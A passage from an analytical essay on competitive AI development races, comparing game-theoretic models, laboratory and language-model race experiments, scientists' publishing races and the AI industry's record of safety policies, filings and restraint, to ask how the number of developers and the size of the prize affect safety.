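The model also keeps the prize the same size after publication, although companies might earn much less if they can all copy one another. Gan counts only the danger that AI escapes its developers' control or pursues unintended goals. Published findings could also help criminals or hostile governments, and that harm might outweigh the benefit of a slower race.

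In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger usually increases when rivals learn how far ahead a developer is. Sharing findings has a different effect, because publication in Gan's model leaves no lead to protect.

Openness about progress can still help developers sustain restraint when they respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

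### What the calibration can't show

Gan's percentages describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. The 18-month period and the 75 percent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. That example also assumes that a strict safety regime would lower the risk to about 40 percent, and Gan uses this assumption to set how quickly safety research reduces danger. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them down.

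The model fixes safety effort, so it leaves out the choice between speed and safety that Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues focus on. Gan notes that if developers could choose their safety effort, they would move all the compute they use to serve customers into safety research, because serving customers has no value in the model. A real company needs the revenue from those customers. Each developer also chooses one research share for the whole period, so it can't react to a rival's progress or slow down after a warning.

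Gan also assumes that racing developers put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, and then chooses κ to produce that figure. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of the 50 percent isn't due to discounting and the hazard externality. This procedure also can't separate the size of the prize from the decisiveness of a lead, because only the product κπ affects the hurdle, so halving either κ or π gives the same 49 percent risk.

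The fitted decisiveness depends heavily on the assumed danger. With a 75 percent starting risk, developers have a strong reason to slow down, so only a decisive contest would keep them racing. Based on Gan's numbers, a year's lead over two equally advanced rivals would raise a developer's chance of winning to only about 36 percent with a 25 percent starting risk, compared with 55 percent at the higher risk. The same research share could therefore come from a decisive contest over a very dangerous technology or from a contest with nearly even odds over a less dangerous one.

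If the starting risk is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push developers beyond the assumed speed, so no contest is needed to explain it. Gan mentions surveys in which AI researchers gave median risks of 5 to 10 percent, but expects the risk at full speed to be higher than those general estimates. The calibration also fails if the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, because each month of exposure is then so dangerous that slowing down from a 50 percent research share brings less benefit.

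### Measurements that could decide between the models

Researchers could test the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster by comparing serious safety failures at leading and trailing developers. The assumption would look weak if failures at trailing developers had harmed anyone outside those companies. Researchers would also need to test whether the first developer's AI could prevent failures elsewhere.

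The models also differ in how developers respond to a newcomer, which could help explain the disagreement. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all developers can see each other's capability, a newcomer changes the leader's behaviour only if it becomes the closest rival. In Polborn's model, a newcomer makes the others more reckless only if it values winning more than they do, or if winning is already worth more than survival.

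Data on chips and staff could show whether new developers divide a fixed pool of these resources. If a new company's orders reduce the supply of chips to its rivals or raise the prices they pay, the fixed pool is a good approximation. If chipmakers expand production to fill those orders, Gan's assumption that developers bring their own compute fits better. Which assumption fits better could change within a few years, because chipmakers need time to build factories.

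To measure the danger a new developer adds, researchers must test whether different companies' models fail in the same dangerous situations, especially when the companies use different safety methods. Counting each company's failures separately wouldn't show whether they overlap.

Decisiveness is easier to measure for commercial success than for military power. Researchers could record how many months ahead a developer was when it released a model, then follow its revenue, customers and research speed after rivals caught up. A lead that lasted only until the next release would suggest a low κ, while one that helped the developer build its next model sooner would suggest a high κ.

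Gan's results also depend on how much safer a system becomes with each extra month of safety research. Developers could estimate this by giving separate teams copies of the same model and different amounts of time to make it safer, then having independent testers look for failures the teams hadn't seen. That would measure progress on failures that testers can detect today, but not on those that might appear only in more capable models.

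## What experiments and other scientific races show

Researchers can run small races with volunteers, change only the number of rivals or the size of the prize, and see what people do. These experiments are useful because nobody can rerun the real AI race with a different number of developers.

### Contests in the laboratory

*Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reviews experiments in which people spend money to win a prize. The results mostly match the raffle model's predictions about size. Total spending rises with the prize, and it rises, or at least doesn't fall, with the number of contestants. The model also predicts that each person will spend less as rivals join, but the evidence for this is weaker because Sheremeta reports only that it may happen.

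In 30 experiments with contests of this type, however, average effort was 72 percent above the Nash equilibrium. If people overspent by that much in a raffle for a prize of 100, two rivals would spend 43 each instead of the predicted 25, and each would net 7 instead of 25. Three rivals would spend about 115 between them and lose money on average, as participants did in some of the experiments.

The amount of overspending depends on the rules. Sheremeta (2013) noted that people also spend too much in all-pay auctions, where the highest spender always wins. In tournaments where luck affects each person's performance, average effort is close to the prediction.

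Some people overspend because they enjoy winning. In one experiment, participants competed for money and then for no prize, and those who spent more when there was no prize also spent more when there was money to win. If winning feels as good as an extra 72 to someone competing for a prize of 100, the raffle model predicts exactly the observed overspending. Doubling the prize would then raise spending by only 58 percent, because the pleasure of winning would stay the same. If the leaders of AI companies also want to win for its own sake, shrinking the market would reduce their spending on the race by less than the raffle model predicts when only the prize matters. People may also overspend because of mistakes, impulsiveness or a wish to do better than others.

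These contests involve no danger, so they are better evidence about how hard rivals try than about how careful they are.

### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, matched them in pairs, and analysed the choices of 338 people from 172 pairs. Each person ran an imaginary company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

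In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all of that player's points. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the pair's maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

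The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules:

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe, and so is the rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, while the rival is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe, while the rival is always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe, and so is the rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |

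Even when the maximum risk was 90 percent, a player could win the whole prize from a careful rival with a single Unsafe move, at little risk. But if both players kept choosing Unsafe at that maximum, they could expect to lose almost everything.

People chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the two higher levels and found no difference. They added the 10 percent level later, and choices at that level differed from those at the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. They also measured how willing each person was to gamble, but this didn't predict who chose Unsafe.

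The rival's last move was a better predictor of whether a player would choose Unsafe. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when players' first moves were left out (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Across all situations, position made no clear difference. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, and warn that the patterns don't prove cause and effect.

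People who fall behind may take more risks, whereas Sheremeta reports that weaker players in ordinary contests put in less effort against stronger ones. The rules may explain the difference. In an ordinary contest, players use up their effort even if they lose. In this race, a player who lost never suffered a setback, so a likely loser gave up nothing by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues' model contains a similar incentive, since a developer's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that developer wins.

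Every race had two players and the same prize, so the experiment can't show how the size of the race affects safety.

### Language models in larger races

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and extended it to up to five companies. In the first five rounds of two-player races, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

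People also differed from one another more than repeated runs of one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among people, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly safe patterns. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 percent of the time, matching people's average, but for different reasons. The rival's last move was the best predictor of people's choices but did little to predict the model's.

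Only two small OpenAI models played in the larger races for which Pham and colleagues compare group sizes. They chose Unsafe this often:

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as companies joined. Even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret, because each additional company made safety less profitable as well as adding a rival. Under the study's payoff rule, three companies that all choose Safe earn a third of a point each per round, four earn nothing, and five lose 0.2 points each. The study also had no matching two-company races and only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level.

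The wording of the instructions mattered much more than the number of companies. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues described the company's executive in six ways, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-taking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

The models may not have fully understood the game either. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it correctly answered 97 percent of the questions about the rules but only 22 percent of those about how a move would change the state of the race. They didn't report the same test for the models in the larger races.

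These results are weak evidence about how firms behave. If one sentence about an executive's attitude can make a cautious player reckless, the results mostly reflect how a model responds to its instructions. A firm's choices also depend on its costs, staff and legal duties, which the game leaves out.

### Scientists racing to publish

Scientists have more at stake than volunteers playing for £2, because publishing first can shape a career. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether more valuable discoveries attract more rivals and lead to hastier work in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Researchers deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure's accuracy, so quality can be measured independently of the protein's importance.

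Their model makes a useful distinction between the prize and the rivals it attracts. A scientist who spends time m on a project before publishing can expect a reward of

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × expected share of the credit.

P is the project's potential, or how much recognition it could bring. Q is the quality of the work, which rises with time, and r is how much less a reward is worth if it comes later. The expected share of the credit falls if a rival may publish first.

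Because P multiplies everything else, doubling it doesn't change how long the scientist should spend if the chance of having a rival stays the same. But scientists put more effort into starting projects with high potential, so each scientist on such a project is more likely to face a rival and has more reason to hurry. In this model, a larger prize makes scientists hurry only because it attracts rivals.

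To measure potential, Hill and Stein predicted how highly cited each structure would be in its first three years. They used only facts researchers could know beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction is rough, since it explains about 18 percent of the variation in citation ranks.

They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. Their main sample contained 16,215 structures from ordinary university and industry laboratories.

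- **Rivalry:** About 6 percent of low-potential structures were in a race, meaning that another team had already deposited the same or a very similar structure when the winner's became public. The chance was 3.8 percentage points higher for high-potential structures.
- **Speed:** Researchers took about two and a half months less to get from experimental data to a finished high-potential structure, a reduction of 11 percent.
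- **Quality:** High-potential structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein tested whether the loss of quality arose because important proteins are harder to study. Accounting for each protein's size, which is a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the estimated loss by only a tenth. When they compared projects by the same lead researcher, work on important proteins was still of lower quality, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

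Hill and Stein also used structural-genomics groups as a comparison. These groups receive public money to map many kinds of protein, and they care less about being first. They publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories. They spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, while other researchers spent less time on them. The quality of the groups' work also fell as potential rose, but by less than that of other researchers. Hill and Stein attribute these differences to competition, which by this measure shortened work on high-potential proteins by more than four months and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

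A survey experiment supports this explanation. Hill and Stein described imaginary projects to researchers in several fields and randomly varied how important or competitive the projects were. The researchers expected more rivals on important projects, and they said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on very competitive ones.

Together, these results are good evidence that a larger prize can attract rivals and make real research hastier. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the number of rivals, because Hill and Stein compare having a rival with not having one. A third team could have a smaller or larger effect than the second.

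Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971, but AI developers would not get a second chance after an AGI catastrophe.

### Do the results carry over to large firms?

Groups don't always behave more cautiously than individuals, so a firm's board may not restrain an executive who is too eager to win. Sheremeta finds more overspending in contests between groups than between individuals. One possible reason is that people are generous to their own side and hostile to the other. However, in many of these experiments each member chooses how much to contribute, whereas a board can set a budget for the whole firm.

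A volunteer who overspends in an experiment loses a little money, but an AI company that keeps overspending needs investors to keep funding it. Those investors could force it to stop long before it overspent by 72 percent, or they could fund years of losses if they expected a large enough prize. The laboratory figure is therefore a poor guide to how much firms will spend, even if firms respond to larger prizes in the same direction as volunteers.

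The structural-genomics groups are the closest parallel to public intervention. Their example suggests that changing what researchers gain from being first can make them rush less, even on important projects. But these groups may attract people who care less about being first, so the same funding might not change the behaviour of researchers who already want to win. A regulator would have to influence firms that still expect large profits from being first.

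A few large firms can also watch one another more closely than thousands of laboratories can. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists can't see their rivals' progress. Players in the AI race experiment saw every move and were more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so. Firms might similarly copy restraint if they could verify it, but a company's safety work is much harder to observe than a move in a game.

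The largest gap in these studies is that no player could cause a disaster for the others. The results give good reason to expect a larger prize to intensify an AI race, but because the studies lacked that shared danger, they can't show whether a third or fifth developer would make the others more or less careful.

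## What the AI industry's record shows

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no other developer offered the public a model as capable. By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shared the lead. Meta and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also build large models. The best Chinese models are some months behind, and a shortage of chips makes it hard for their developers to catch up. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest.

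The order among the leaders changes quickly. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but warned that the lead could be brief, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI by the third quarter because of unpopular Claude models and OpenAI's impressive Astra. Anthropic's revenue still rose 45 percent in those three months, so a company can lose the lead for a while and remain commercially competitive.

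### Money and computing power

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from about $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion*. It took in another $16.8 billion in the third quarter. The company was worth around $4 billion in September 2023, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that investors valued it at $965 billion in 2026, about 240 times as much. OpenAI's last valuation was $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

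Computing power has grown more slowly than these sums, but still very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which would mean about a tenfold rise over the two and a half years to mid-2026. Growth in 2023 was roughly sixfold.

Some developers expect a far larger market. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* reports that SpaceX's share-sale filing describes a potential market of $28.5 trillion, about 80 percent of it from business applications. The world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion on IT and software, so the essay infers that SpaceX is counting on businesses to spend money on AI that they now spend on office workers' wages. Even if that hope is exaggerated, it can push developers to race each other.

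The developers also depend on one another in ways that a count of rivals doesn't capture. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns part of Anthropic. Gains on stakes in private AI companies made up nearly 60 percent of Alphabet's and Amazon's income in the first quarter of 2026. A company that profits from its rival's success has less to lose by coming second, which would lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

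### When a rival moved first

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a rival's release making a developer hurry. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January 2023, the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February and opened it to the public in March.

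Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) then reported that staff who tested Bard had urged the company not to launch it, and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority. Given the timing and the internal presentation, ChatGPT very likely changed Google's behaviour. The case is weaker evidence about how developers treat the risk of a catastrophe, because the danger that staff described was mostly bad advice and false answers, and Google had an unusually valuable search business to protect.

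The reaction to DeepSeek is harder to interpret. The Chinese company released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it would be ready in about two weeks. Its release is therefore not evidence that OpenAI sped up, although Altman's post is good evidence that the company intended to.

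Anthropic's Dario Amodei responded to DeepSeek by calling for stricter export controls on chips. He argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the industry's existing trend. A new rival can therefore lead a developer to try to slow that rival down as well as speed up its own work.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had only days to check new models for serious dangers, compared with months for earlier ones. One person who tested GPT-4 had six months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

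The shorter testing times are well documented, but their cause and their effect on safety have to be inferred. A company that releases a small improvement every few weeks can't test each one for six months, and may not need to. Less frequent testing can even be more thorough. In October 2024, Anthropic relaxed its testing schedule from every three months to every six in most cases, and said the old schedule had led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones.

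### What safety policies say about rivals

The three leading developers have each published policies for dangerous capabilities and made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* warned that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole field adopts them, and that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too.

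In April 2025, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* to state explicitly that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can follow a reckless rival, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

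Anthropic has changed its policy the most. The first version, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. It attributed this to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reports that an executive saw no sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

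Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives a fuller explanation. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. This resembles Polborn's model, where the least careful player sets the risk for everyone. But Anthropic also writes that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the commitment because of what it expected rivals to do, before any rival had forced it to choose.

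The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate AI research, the policy recommends that developers show that even attackers backed by powerful states could not steal the model. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and test its safeguards, but it does not guarantee that level of protection. Part of this difference comes from competitive pressure, and the rest may come from technical difficulty, since nobody yet knows how to provide such strong security at reasonable cost.

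An appendix sets out when Anthropic would delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research:

| What rivals are doing | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| No rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model can make a strong case for safety | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
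| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| At least one rival continues with weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

These rules make restraint harder as the number of developers grows, because the two strictest commitments then apply less often, even if no single developer becomes less careful. Suppose each rival with a highly capable model has an independent 80 percent chance of making a strong case for safety. The chance that all of them can do so is 64 percent with two rivals but 33 percent with five. Extra rivals also make it less likely that Anthropic is the only developer with such a model.

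In an amended filing in November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the policy's test for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones. OpenAI is automating its research too, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no rival will soon have a similar model.

The policy also covers cases where Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high but wants to continue because its own models add little to that risk. Anthropic must then publish an analysis of its rivals and describe what it has done to raise awareness of the danger. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must approve the risk report. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use competition as an excuse, but they don't prevent it from going ahead.

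Some other recent changes tightened Anthropic's policy and others loosened it. In April 2026, the company added that it might pause even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and let the trust request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July, it changed who must receive the unredacted reports from most of the staff to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth. In May 2025, it had narrowed one of its security standards to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released the first model under that standard. Anthropic said it did so because the dangers in question didn't depend on such insiders stealing a model, though the timing might suggest a rush to release.

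Outsiders disagree about how much of the February change to blame on competition. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz considers competitive pressure an oversimplified but not wrong explanation, and reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's October 2026 filing describes the same conflict in financial terms. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company tells investors its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. The company warns that capabilities may then "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

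The filing also shows why slowing down would be expensive. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at about $750 billion, roughly eleven years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of its contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, while customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. In the year to September, about 11,900 large customers supplied 74 percent of its revenue, according to Sacra. If a pause led those customers to switch to a competitor's better model, Anthropic would lose income while still owing much of the money for computing.

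These commitments could keep a company racing even if its rivals became less of a threat, because it would still need rapid growth to pay its bills. But they are also partly a result of the race. Anthropic admits that it underestimated its computing needs in the past, and a company that fears running short while rivals grow has a reason to order more than it would without competitors.

According to Nolan, Anthropic also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. This is an example of the hazard externality, since a company can't compensate its victims for losses that exceed its own assets plus what its insurers can pay. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, so ignorance of the danger can't explain why the company continues.

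The risk section of Anthropic's filing runs to more than 90 pages. Lawyers have good reason to list every conceivable danger, because a company that has warned its investors is harder to sue. The warnings are therefore weak evidence of how likely each danger is. The financial commitments are much stronger evidence, because Anthropic has signed the contracts.

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders will have limited power to demand faster development. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its investors' financial interests against the interests of those it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust can elect a majority of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder decisions. This arrangement protects managers who want to slow down, but the company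 could still lose customers if they do.

### What departing staff said

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, then resigned that September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). *The State of AI* reports that Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that safety work at Anthropic is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

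Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, but judged current models to be low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

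People who resign in protest are more critical than the average employee, and outsiders can't check most of what they describe. But "Pacing the Frontier", which was signed by employees, expressed a similar concern about competition. Coxon's account is also more specific than a general complaint, because it attributes the pressure on safety work to rivals' speed rather than to a lack of good intentions. None of this testimony, however, compares a developer's behaviour before and after the number of its rivals changed.

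### Cases of restraint

Developers have sometimes held back even though rivals were close. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but kept it for safety research. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained that it began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic's restraint delayed the start of the chatbot race by a few months at most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. It ended when releasing Claude would no longer push the frontier forward, as one would expect from a developer that wants to avoid both starting a race and losing one.

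In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of a model that anyone could download, saying that it needed to run more safety tests and couldn't take the model back once it was out. It released the model less than four weeks later. Such a short delay sacrifices little, so it shows that OpenAI was willing to wait for some extra safety, but not how much it would give up for it.

Anthropic lost more in a dispute with the US government. The company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

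*The AGI Windfall Mirage* reports that the government moved defence work to OpenAI, as the models of racing would predict when one developer turns down a customer. It also reports that a rush of paying subscribers left OpenAI for Anthropic in protest, so some customers do reward a developer for setting limits, at least when the limits concern something they understand and care about. *Two Anthropics* treats the case as an illustration of what a developer can lose by enforcing a safety limit. But the dispute was about how the military could use existing models, so it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would give up a lead to reduce the risk of losing control of a future model.

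In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld both their methods and the names of the algorithms. The two rivals clearly gave up the prestige of a major discovery to protect the public. But they found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and did not announce a halt to developing them, so they showed restraint in what they published but not in how fast they developed models. Such similar discoveries at about the same time also suggest that neither company has a long lead it could use to work on safety.

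Safety budgets can grow even if a company's priorities stay the same. Suppose a developer always spends the equivalent of 5 percent of its revenue on safety research and 50 percent on making models more capable. If its half-yearly revenue rises from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion, as Anthropic's did, its safety spending rises from $60 million to about $815 million, while its capabilities spending rises from $600 million to more than $8 billion. Whether the larger safety budget makes the developer safer depends on how much harder its new models are to control.

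### Why the record can't separate the causes

Between 2023 and 2026, the number of leading developers rose from one to three, Anthropic's value rose about 240-fold, and models went from answering questions to doing a growing share of AI research. Anthropic also dropped its pause commitment in this period. More rivals, a larger prize, or more capable models could each explain that decision. Capability could matter because a promise to pause is easy to keep while no model comes close to triggering it.

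Anthropic's own explanation doesn't establish its motives, because a company has reason to blame its rivals for a decision that also protects its revenue. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic confidentially filed for its share sale on 1 June 2026, and three days later its research institute argued that the world should keep the option to slow or pause frontier AI. That timing fits both a sincere wish for a common rule and a wish to look responsible to investors, so the two motives are hard to tell apart.

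Google has large profits from search and advertising, while Anthropic depends on AI for its income, yet both have made some safeguards conditional on what others do. This suggests that dependence on AI revenue is not the only cause, but the evidence is limited because the companies also face similar laws and read one another's policies. *Two Anthropics* also argues that similar safety frameworks don't prove that Anthropic led its rivals to adopt better ones, because shared regulatory pressure could have done so.

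A sudden change in only one cause would be more informative. DeepSeek's R1 comes closest, because it added a strong competitor almost overnight while American models stayed the same. But it also made investors doubt how much developers could earn, as the fall in Nvidia's shares showed, so the number of rivals and the expected prize changed together. The Pentagon dispute reduced the prize for Anthropic without changing the number of its rivals. But the dispute peaked in the month Anthropic published its new safety policy, and a surge in other customers' spending soon outweighed the lost government work.

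## How the number of parties and the stakes affect agreements to slow down

An agreement to slow down has to hold among everyone who could race, whatever their motives. Having more parties makes it harder to reach and easier to break. A larger prize increases the reward for breaking the agreement, but also the benefit of keeping it.

### Why larger groups find it harder to agree

Six developers form 15 pairs and ten form 45, and any developer can hold out for better terms. The leader would like to freeze everyone's position, while the others would like to catch up first.

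The raffle model shows how the temptation to cheat grows. Suppose contenders compete for a prize of 100 every month and agree to spend half the Nash equilibrium amount. One secretly spends whatever is best for itself. When the others notice, everyone goes back to equilibrium spending.

| Contenders | Monthly gain from cheating | Monthly loss after a collapse | Months of collapse that cancel one month of cheating |
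|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 12.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 11.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

A party that cheats on a ten-party agreement can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 36 percent, while one that cheats on a two-party agreement can raise it only from 50 to 65 percent. Each of the ten also has less to lose, because the savings from the agreement are split ten ways. If the others take six months to notice the cheating, letting the agreement collapse for two months is enough to punish one of two parties, but punishing one of ten takes more than ten months. The other nine would also suffer during the collapse, so they may prefer to overlook the cheating.

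Some parties may never sign an agreement to slow down. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal for controlling artificial superintelligence, credits the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. The draft considers a single superintelligence built outside the treaty about as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so a treaty that covered almost everyone would not be enough.

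### What a larger prize does to an agreement

Doubling the prize in the raffle doubles both the gain from cheating and the loss after the agreement collapses, so the last column of the table stays the same. But a penalty fixed in advance may no longer deter cheating. With two parties, a fine of 5 a month is enough when the prize is 100 and cheating brings in 4.3, but not when the prize is 200 and cheating brings in 8.6. If one victory settles the race for good, cheaters can't be punished in later months.

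Gan's model of three developers shows both effects. Under a common rule, a month of delay needs to remove a danger of only 0.25 percent for a developer to accept it.

| Prize's share of industry value | Hurdle for a racing developer | Risk in a race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.5% | 49% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 75% | 6% |
| 0.75 | 12% | 81% | 6% |

The common rule removes 75 percentage points of risk with the largest of these prizes, compared with 43 with the smallest. But the largest prize would also give a developer much more reason to break a promise to follow the rule. Larger stakes therefore strengthen the case for an enforceable rule over promises.

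### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing pays even if the other party is certain to hold back. When the risk is high in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, racing pays only if the rival races too, which game theorists call an assurance game. These invented payoffs to one developer give an example:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 50 | 10 |
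| Developer races | 45 | 20 |

A developer facing a careful rival gets a payoff of 45 if it races and 50 if it holds back, because the extra danger from racing outweighs the better chance of winning. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than a two in three chance that its rival will too.

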